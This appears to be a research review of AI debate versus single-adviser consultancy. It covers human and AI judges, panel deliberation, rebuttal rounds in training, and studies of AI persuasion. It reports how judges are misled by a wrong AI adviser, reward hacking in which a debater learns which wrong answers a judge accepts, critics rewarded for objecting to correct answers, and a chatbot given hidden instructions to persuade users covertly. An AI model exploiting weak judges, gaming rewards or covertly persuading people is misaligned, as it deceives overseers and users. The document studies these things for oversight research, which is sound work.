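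| COVID-19 claims, debate | 15% (43 of 283) | 45% (74 of 165) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 31% (85 of 275) | 46% (79 of 173) |

In both studies, debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges who started with the correct answer and kept it. Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did, although people usually hope it will correct more. Helping judges keep correct answers is still valuable, because it makes them harder for a dishonest AI to exploit.

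Debate's final accuracy was 15.2 points higher than consultancy's among mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher among skeptical judges, though the difference among skeptics was not statistically reliable. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptics.

The mainstream judges did worse in consultancy largely because they were easier to mislead. When a judge was right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges gave in 60% of the time and skeptics did 39% of the time. People who accept official advice on COVID-19 may also be more willing to trust a fluent source that cites references, but the study didn't test this.

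Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study had strong views on the subject, but in 133 of the 223 consultancy sessions where the AI consultant opposed them (60%), they switched to its side after about 11 minutes. These figures seem to contradict the paper's claim that disagreement in consultancy "frequently triggers resistance".

Judges who began with the right answer but were unsure of it benefited most from debate. When their initial confidence was 40 or lower, 41% abandoned the right answer in consultancy, compared with 12% in debate. When it was above 70, 27% abandoned it in consultancy and 13% in debate.

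Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gave an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than always saying 50%.

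### How good would a lone adviser have to be?

The comparison depends heavily on consultants being wrong half the time. In the COVID-19 study, when the consultant was right, judges who had started out right stayed right 90% of the time, and 75% of those who had started out wrong came round. When it was wrong, the figures were 49% and 19%. If 63% of judges start out right, as they did before the debates, their final accuracy is

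- with a right consultant: 0.63 × 90% + 0.37 × 75% ≈ 84%
- with a wrong consultant: 0.63 × 49% + 0.37 × 19% ≈ 38%

Human judges were 70% accurate with debate. With a single consultant, they were 84% accurate when the consultant was right and 38% accurate when it was wrong. A consultant that was right 70% of the time would therefore match debate (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 38% ≈ 70%), and one that was right more often would do better.

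Many current models would pass that mark on many subjects. But on the claims such a consultant got wrong, a judge would be right only 38% of the time, while with debate she might still be right about 70% of the time. In practice, debate would probably do worse than that, because the claims a model gets wrong tend to be the hard ones. A single reliable adviser may be enough for someone who only wants good answers, but debate looks much better for finding a model's mistakes.

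### Do two steady debaters cancel out?

A natural explanation for these results is that judges move toward an adviser who holds a steady position. A lone consultant would then influence the judge unopposed, while the influence of two equally steady debaters would cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the arguments. The COVID-19 data allow a partial test because they show how often judges switched when the consultant agreed with them, when it opposed them, and when they heard both sides.

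| What the judge heard | Right judges who switched | Wrong judges who switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A consultant who agreed with her | 10% | 19% |
| A consultant who opposed her | 51% | 75% |
| Both sides in a debate | 15% | 45% |

In a debate, the judge has an ally in the debater who shares her opinion. Having this ally cut the rate of switching sides from 51% to 15% when the judge was right and from 75% to 45% when she was wrong. Asch's participants got similar protection from a single partner who agreed with them.

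A lone consultant who disagreed with the judge was about one and a half times as likely to change her mind when she was wrong as when she was right. In debate, the judge was three times as likely to switch when she was wrong as when she was right. If only the opposing AI's steadiness mattered, right and wrong judges would have switched equally often in both settings. The second debater seems to remove some influence that true and false cases share, so the influence that remains depends more on who is right.

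That fits the idea of cancelling, but the shared influence could be something other than steadiness. A lone consultant also sounds confident, chooses which facts to mention, and benefits from any belief that AI knows best. An opponent can counter each of these. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that when people played the consultant in earlier experiments, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent could have pointed to that evidence without being steady.

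An experiment in *Confirmation bias* gives better evidence that persistence isn't needed. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from an older OpenAI model. They knew the model was usually right, and its own answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half of them read one argument for each answer before chatting with the model.

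Participants tended to move toward the model's own answer, but those who had read both arguments moved less. Their log-odds on that answer rose by an average of 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the others. For someone who starts at 50%, this is the difference between ending at about 74% and about 83%. The two arguments were only a starting point for the chat. Reading the opposing one once was enough to weaken the model's influence, even though no opponent defended it over several rounds.

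Reading both arguments also made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the difference was not reliable. The model alone scored 75%. Unlike in the COVID-19 study, people who saw both sides had slightly worse Brier scores, so reading a counter-argument doesn't always make people's confidence more realistic.

When AI judges heard an advocate on each side, the advocates' effects almost cancelled out, and the judges mostly stuck to their assigned beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief and then had it judge the same material. Consultancy pulled both kinds of judge toward the middle, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% among those with the true belief and rising from 11% to 21% among those with the false one. After a debate, accuracy went from 91%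 to 93% and from 13% to 8%, respectively. Among people with false beliefs, it rose from 20% to 44%, so the arguments had some effect on them. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers told the model to take its assigned belief into account but didn't tell the people to do so.

Presentation can sway human judges even when an AI debater faces an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that features of presentation unrelated to correctness moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

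No study has yet varied how firmly AI debaters hold their positions before human judges. Researchers could write debates and single-adviser sessions (consultancies) in which the facts stay the same but the advocates either hold firm throughout or waver halfway through. If the two debaters' steadiness cancels out, making both waver should hardly change the verdicts, while making a lone consultant waver should considerably reduce its influence. If wavering makes little difference in either format, the consultant's advantage comes from being the only one to speak.

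### A question that nobody debated

In a further experiment by Carro and colleagues, 89 judges answered a narrow question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. After a debate about American policy in the 1970s, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Of the answers to the first question, 50.56% were right, compared with 58.43% for the second.

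Of the AI debate experiments covered here, this one comes closest to measuring indirect influence. But nobody answered the same question before and after, so the rise of about 8 points could partly reflect easier second questions. The researchers therefore tested whether 58.43% was better than guessing, and found that it was not reliably better (confidence interval 49% to 67%).

As a rough comparison, people in the human experiments answered about 48.5% of these narrow questions correctly before reading anything. If the second questions were typical, the debate probably helped by around 10 points, about as much as it helped on the question under debate. The improvement came from judges with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, while the other judges' accuracy fell from 73% to 71%.

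Even a reliable result would not have counted as conversion in Moscovici's sense. The debaters had to argue from the general belief, so one of them openly told the judge that supersonic passenger aircraft existed. A judge who accepted this could infer that the accident probably involved a commercial flight. To test for conversion, an experimenter would have to ask each judge both questions and see whether those who rejected a debater's answer still moved toward it on the related question. A control group would need to answer both questions without reading a debate.

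Conversion theory also predicts a larger change on the related question than on the disputed one. Final accuracy differed by less than 1 point between the two experiments, but the interval ran from roughly 15 points lower to 13 points higher, so there could still be a sizeable effect in either direction.

### Voting and talking

Most debate proposals assume a single judge, but several judges might make up for one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues simulated this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any human protocol in the study.

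Weighting votes by confidence can let a lone dissenter win. If two judges choose one answer with confidence 40 each and the third chooses the other with confidence 90, the third judge wins by 90 to 80. This makes sense only if confident judges are more often right, as they were in this study, at least after a debate. Judgments with confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. The rule would be harder to justify after consultancy, where confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

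Weighting helped very little, however, giving the right answer in only two more groups than a plain majority did, both before and after the debate. The 19-point gain also slightly overstates how much the debate helped individuals in these groups, who improved by 13 points, because taking a majority moves accuracy further from 50%. Three independent judges who are each right 45% of the time produce a correct majority 42.5% of the time, and three who are each right 60% of the time produce one 64.8% of the time. Voting would likewise exaggerate the harm done by a misleading debate.

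Discussing a debate with other people did not improve accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Only 13 people changed their answer, too few to show whether correct dissenters were more likely than mistaken ones to keep theirs. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

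### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues used AI judges, which let them run enough panels to see which side gave in. They instructed some judges on each panel to hold the true general belief and the others the false one, so that one side outnumbered the other by one judge. The panels read a debate and then deliberated for three rounds.

In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during deliberation 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. The gap was much larger when the panel had to agree, at 53.8% against 5.1%. Moscovici thought a persistent minority could reverse this pattern, but these results don't test that idea because the minority judges weren't instructed to persist.

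The table shows how often minority judges gave way, depending on whether their side was right.

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, correct minorities gave up their position more often than mistaken ones, even though correct minority judges in the three-judge panels were initially slightly more confident (81.5 against 78.7). Initial confidence was therefore a poor predictor of which judges would keep their position. In mixed panels, mistaken minorities gave up their position more often.

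The evidence is stronger for the reversal than for the original pattern. When all three judges on a panel were the same model, the gap between correct and mistaken minorities was not reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The effect of mixing models was clear with seven judges but not with three.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical models could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The challenge is weak because the models were judges talking to one another, without a debater's task of winning by exposing the other side's errors. Their false beliefs also came from an instruction, so they may have held on to those beliefs only because they were following it.

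The same point offers another explanation for the mixed panels, whose judges ran on several different models and had invented demographic profiles. The instruction to hold a false belief worked least well on these judges, which is one reason they were more accurate before the debate began. Their mistaken minorities may have given way because they had never fully adopted the false belief, rather than because a variety of models improves discussion. The experiment also can't separate the effect of different models from that of different profiles.

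*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) gives another reason not to rely on variety alone. It studied discussions among models of differing ability and found that accuracy sometimes fell as the discussion went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often switched from right answers to wrong ones in response to their peers' reasoning.

Accuracy fell most when the judges had to agree. Among three-judge panels with a correct majority, the group's answer was right 92.6% of the time after the debate but only 81.9% after the judges had to agree, a loss of 20 panels out of 188. However, the researchers counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong, and about 16 panels across the whole condition failed to agree. In up to 16 of the 20 lost panels, then, one mistaken judge may have refused to change their answer without persuading anyone else. A lone holdout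 can't cause this kind of loss when judges vote separately and don't have to agree.

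## Extra rounds of argument before an AI judge

The AI panels in Carro and colleagues' study read debates of a fixed length, so the results can't show whether the later rounds helped. They do show that AI judges respond differently to debate. Among judges with no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

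Extra rounds were originally meant to narrow the debate. OpenAI explained that when the full reasoning is too long to show the judge, debaters can argue about simpler and simpler claims until they reach one the judge can check directly. The format that Anthropic (2023) described doesn't require this narrowing. The judge evaluates the whole conversation, so a debater can use later turns to repeat an earlier argument.

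### Debates with and without replies

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with opening statements alone. They used 976 programming problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the right output grid. Working alone, the debaters solved 61% to 74% of the problems, and their weaker judges solved 13% to 65%.

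In the opening, the proposer gave a solution and the critic said whether it agreed and why. A full debate added two rounds in which both sides wrote replies at the same time. The judge then accepted or rejected the solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Errors, full debate | Errors, openings only | Share of errors that endorsed a wrong answer (full / openings) | Verdicts that differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
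| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 8.3% | 9.2% | 100% / 100% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 19.3% | 20.0% | 96% / 96% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 12.1% | 11.3% | 72% / 70% | 3.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.9% | 18.0% | 80% / 82% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 22.4% | 22.6% | 67% / 49% | 13.4% |

The replies changed the error rate by at most about 1 percentage point. For the first three judges, the critic's opening reduced errors much more than the replies did. Their error rates were 19%, 30% and 20% when the proposer defended its solution without a critic. In most of the remaining errors, the judge endorsed a wrong answer.

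In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added competition mathematics. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If a proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38. Across eight combinations of models and tasks, judges scored an average of 0.005 lower after a full debate than after the openings alone.

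Extra rounds from a single speaker could make AI judges perform noticeably worse. In mathematics, letting the proposer keep defending its solution without a critic lowered all three judges' scores by 0.07 to 0.11. On puzzles and code, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.05. After reading transcripts, the researchers concluded that the one-sided defence had led weaker judges to agree with wrong answers.

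The comparison probably understates how much a reply can matter in a real dispute. Critics agreed with the proposer in 68% to 82% of debates, so most replies had no objection to answer. Testing replies only where the critic objected would be more informative.

The extra rounds mostly made Qwen3-4B, the judge with the most changed verdicts, more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The small net effect hid this large shift. The replies moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. Since the proposer was right about 65% of the time, the published error rates imply that the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 83% to 89% for right answers and from 32% to 43% for wrong ones. Its acceptance therefore became weaker evidence that an answer was right, with the likelihood ratio falling from about 2.6 to 2.1.

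### Replies that answer an objection

Some of the transcripts contain both useful replies and repetition. In one puzzle, the critic rejected a correct grid because it had misread a 6 as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, which gave the judge something to check, but the critic repeated its claim without rereading the grid. In a programming problem, the critic's trace of a correct program left out a step that lowered a counter. The proposer pointed this out, but the critic repeated the trace.

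The proposer's replies in these examples were informative because they would have been hard to give if the objection had been sound. The critic could have repeated itself just as easily whether it was right or wrong, so a judge should give the repetition almost no weight, just like repeated refusals to change an answer.

A judge can also wrongly dismiss new information that arrives late. In its final speech in a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and accepted the wrong solution with 99% confidence.

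The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts and record whether judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking. With openings alone, the gpt-oss judge checked in 16% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 25%. With replies, the figures were 31% and 53%. With no critic, both judges checked more often still, in 61% to 82% of cases. The increase with replies looks a little like the validation that Moscovici expected a persistent dissenter to prompt, but the higher rates without a critic make it more likely that a critic's verdict gave the judges something to defer to.

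### Training on an AI judge's verdicts

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. One risk is reward hacking, in which the model gets more reward without doing the task better, for example by learning which wrong answers the judge accepts.

In the mathematics experiments that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, a judge decided whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge read either her solution alone (one speaker) or her solution and Bob's criticism of it (two speakers). In a third format, Alice also wrote a rebuttal to Bob before the judge decided.

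They measured accuracy as the share of Alice's final answers that matched a reference answer, which they kept out of training. To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses scores about 0.

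Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is about 0.69. If Alice then learns to get 24 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, the judge's MCC falls to about 0.14. Her win rate rises from 69% to 87% even though her answers are no better.

Preliminary experiments found no advantage in adding a rebuttal with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, MCC held up best in training with a rebuttal, next best with two speakers and worst with one, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, her accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy under the standard judge with two speakers.

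### Why both results can hold

In both studies, capable judges gained little from a rebuttal. The studies appear to conflict about weaker judges, probably because the critics gave the proposers more to answer in one study than in the other.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the solution, and it objected to a correct one in only 1% to 11% of debates. Bob's reward, by contrast, depended on the judge rejecting Alice's solution. Late in training he rarely conceded, even though Alice was right about three-quarters of the time, so most of his objections must have been to correct answers. A judge who can't check such an objection alone needs to hear Alice's reply.

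The studies also measured different things. Elasky and colleagues counted errors in single verdicts from models they had not trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues followed a judge through many training steps, so a small improvement in its verdicts could add up.

This explanation doesn't fit every result. Qwen3-4B was a weak judge paired with the critic most prone to false objections, and replies made it reject fewer right answers. But a rebuttal can also defend a wrong answer against a valid objection, and the judge accepted more wrong answers too, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

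Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) provides further evidence that replies help judges with little ability to check. The researchers sampled many solutions, critiques and rebuttals, then selected the solutions the judge favoured, as a stand-in for training that takes less compute. The judge gave its verdict in a single token, so it could not reason first. Adding a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and grid puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs.

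In one control, a lone proposer could think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, so extra computation doesn't explain those gains. But the control didn't give the judge more text to read, so it can't rule out that repetition affected the judge.

The order of speakers may also matter. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift*, trained models in debates of two and four turns, always with the critic last. In four-turn debates, their weak judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The researchers attribute this drop to the critic speaking last and to the lack of any reward for honest criticism. The proposer's solutions kept improving anyway. In Kenton and colleagues' rebuttal format, Alice spoke last instead.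 Each order helps whoever speaks last, so a fair test of extra rounds would have to vary the speaking order separately from the number of rounds.

### Does conceding pay?

Neither paper measured concessions. Elasky and colleagues recorded whether the critic agreed at the start, but neither side could switch position afterwards. Kenton and colleagues had the impression, from a partly automated reading of transcripts, that Bob conceded often early in training and rarely later, but they did not report how often he conceded or whether his concessions were accurate.

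Still, the reward is a clear reason to expect that debaters won't concede. Bob's reward is his share of the judge's eight votes, so if he concedes that Alice's answer is right and all eight go to her, he gets nothing. If he objects and wins one vote, he gets 0.125. Objecting therefore raises his expected reward whenever it has any chance of winning a vote, even if he knows that Alice is right. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but after training he behaved the same way with or without that instruction.

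Alice had even less room to concede. Her instructions for the rebuttal were to argue as hard as she could against the critique. The judge's decision depended only on her original answer, so she could not earn credit by admitting an error and correcting it. The judge was told to expect Alice to defend her solution even if it was wrong.

Elasky and colleagues describe a different reward. When the two sides disagree, the winner gains points and the other side loses points. When they agree, both lose points if the answer is wrong, and neither gains or loses any if it is right. Suppose every gain or loss is one point and the judge is always right. A critic who thinks the answer is right with probability p expects p − 1 points from agreeing and 1 − 2p from objecting, so it should agree when p is above two-thirds.

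The judge will sometimes be wrong, but this reward is harder to exploit. A critic that knows the answer is right gains from objecting only if it can win more than half the time, whereas Bob gains from a single vote in eight. The researchers plan to train models with this reward but have not yet reported doing so.

Two of Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggest that rewarding concessions may be hard in practice. Preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether he did so by supporting a right solution or exposing a wrong one. Bob learned to do this only slowly, although separate training showed that he could tell right solutions from wrong ones. This may have been because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the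 judge too rarely changed them.

### Rules that could discourage repetition

Several rules might make later turns more informative, but researchers have tested few of them in training.

| Rule | Intended effect | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score each claim once | Later turns earn credit only for new evidence or a reply to an objection | No |
| Reward accurate concessions | Debaters gain by dropping points they can't support | Only in part: Kenton and colleagues' experiment with reference answers |
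| Penalise a critic whose objection the proposer shows to be unfounded | Repeating a refuted point becomes costly | No; Wells and colleagues propose it |
| Make final statements simultaneous | Nobody gets an unanswered last word | Not as a fix in training; Wells and colleagues propose it |
| Reward critics for checks the judge can carry out | Objections come with a counterexample or test | No; Elasky and colleagues propose it |
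| Limit the length of replies | Debaters have less room to repeat themselves | Yes, up to 150 words, but for game balance |
| Add a round only if the critic objects | Replies always have something to answer | No |

Scoring each claim once is the most direct rule, but someone has to decide when two sentences make the same claim. Debaters could learn to repeat a claim in different words or split one claim into five. The rule might also penalise a clearer explanation of an earlier point, which a weak judge could need. Giving credit for answering a specific objection would probably work better, though the judge would still have to check that the answer was true.

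Adding a round only after an objection would be easier to try, and it would save money. A full debate with Claude Opus cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for openings alone. Since the critics agreed with the proposer in at least two-thirds of debates, most debates could stop after the opening.

The effect of repetition also needs a direct test. Researchers could show the judge the same openings alone, with real replies, or with paraphrases of the openings as long as the replies. If the paraphrases moved verdicts toward the debater who had more of them, the judge would be rewarding repetition, and training on its verdicts would probably teach debaters to repeat themselves.

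## Persuasion tests: one conversation, eight weeks and later follow-ups

A debater has only a few turns in which to repeat itself, but a chatbot that someone uses every day could return to the same point for weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether this changes people's opinions. They built their own chatbot service, and registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks. The researchers then divided 3,160 of these people at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

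- **Covert persuasion** (1,422 people): a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- **One open conversation** (632 people): participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, a chatbot then argued openly against their view of basic income.
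- **Control** (1,106 people): participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a chat about autumn.

Covert persuasion moved opinions 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's side, while the open conversation moved them 0.36. On a survey question about a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The interval around the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could easily be zero.

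Timing explains part of this gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the previous 24 hours, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. These groups were not random subsets, but the pattern suggests that some of the influence had already faded.

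### Repetition without a visible dispute

Seven weekly surveys showed no drift in opinion toward the chatbot's side, which is evidence against the idea that repetition alone builds up influence. The researchers also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to argue its side. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 conversations in which it did so, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but opinions moved no further in the first group than in the second.

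This is evidence against the idea that hearing a view a few more times is enough to change someone's mind. It is much weaker evidence about heavy repetition, because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had mentioned the topic to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and those people averaged about 2.7 such conversations in eight weeks.

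The experiment is an even weaker test of open dissent. Conversion theory depends on a visible conflict, and the hidden instruction was meant to hide it. When asked whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, people in the covert group gave ratings only 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group's. The open conversation raised the equivalent rating by 1.55 standard deviations. A chatbot that mentions a subject once and moves on also has little chance to show that it will keep its position when someone objects.

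The open conversation did involve a visible conflict, and it moved many people. But the test didn't include a chatbot that wavered, so it can't show how much of the 21 points came from steadiness. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer to repeated open discussion, because its participants talked to one of four models about the same topic, such as climate change, over four weeks. The researchers measured persuasion after each session. That design could show whether influence builds up, but it would still need a wavering model for comparison.

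### What makes a single conversation persuasive

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

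| Persuader | Shift in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen crowd workers (132) | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters (56) | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching (43) | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

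The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

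Sounding certain did not explain the AI's advantage over the human persuaders. The AI used fewer intensifying words than they did, although it also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead. The experiments did not vary whether a persuader kept its position when challenged, which is different from using confident wording.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 people, points the same way. It estimated that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence worked better than seven other instructions, including storytelling and moral appeals. But when one version of GPT-4o followed this instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A test of steadiness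 therefore has to keep the number and quality of claims the same, because a steady adviser might otherwise persuade more people only by making more claims.

### How much of the effect remains

The longest-lasting effect on a disputed belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. In the first study, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two months later, the average had moved by 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2 points either way.

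These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed a correction. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows in the public data. The main finding is probably still sound. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, still show a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, from Retraction Watch, adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

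Changes in policy opinions have been less durable. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

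Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted. Some evidence comes from an earlier pilot on the same service, in which participants discussed social media with a chatbot that either argued for its benefits to mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first, but the shift was only 0.03 about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions.

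*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that its 400 participants became more willing to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, and that the effect was the same size two weeks later.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of first effect remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A conspiracy theory the participant believed | 2 months | About 100% |
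| UK policy, 2025 study | 1 month | 36–42% |
| UK policy, 2026 study | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Social media and mental health | About 9 weeks | 16% |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |

The effects of the conspiracy conversations may have lasted longer because the AI answered each person's own evidence. People also keep hearing arguments on both sides of political issues, which could pull their opinions back. But these are only guesses, because the studies differed in their models, participants and questions. The form of the conversation may matter less than its content. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a personalised AI tutor at first corrected misconceptions better than a textbook, but much of this advantage had disappeared after two months.

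### Did any effect grow?

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report the only persuasive effect among these studies that grew over time. In their experiment, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient judgment if the rating was high and a stricter one if it was low. In other conversations, a neutral chatbot avoided moral questions. The average persuasion score rose from 0.087 right afterwards to 0.158 two weeks later.

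But the score for the neutral conversations rose too, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. That change is far too small to detect with 47 people at follow-up. Between the two measurements, the ratings themselves fell by another 0.17 points where the chatbot had argued for leniency, but they fell by the same amount after the neutral conversations. There is therefore no good evidence here that the chatbot's influence grew.

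A second result from this experiment is closer to what Moscovici predicted. Participants also rated how severely the person should be punished, which the chatbot had no instruction to influence. After the chatbot argued for stricter moral standards, these ratings rose reliably only at the two-week follow-up, which would be a delayed change on a related question. However, the result came from just 26 people and was one of several the researchers tested, and the overall effect on punishment had disappeared by that follow-up. The finding justifies a larger study but isn't strong evidence of conversion.

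### What current tests could detect

Persuasion tests of the leading models now mostly follow one design. People rate a statement, talk to a model told to persuade them, and rate the statement again. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used this design in both of the large British studies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

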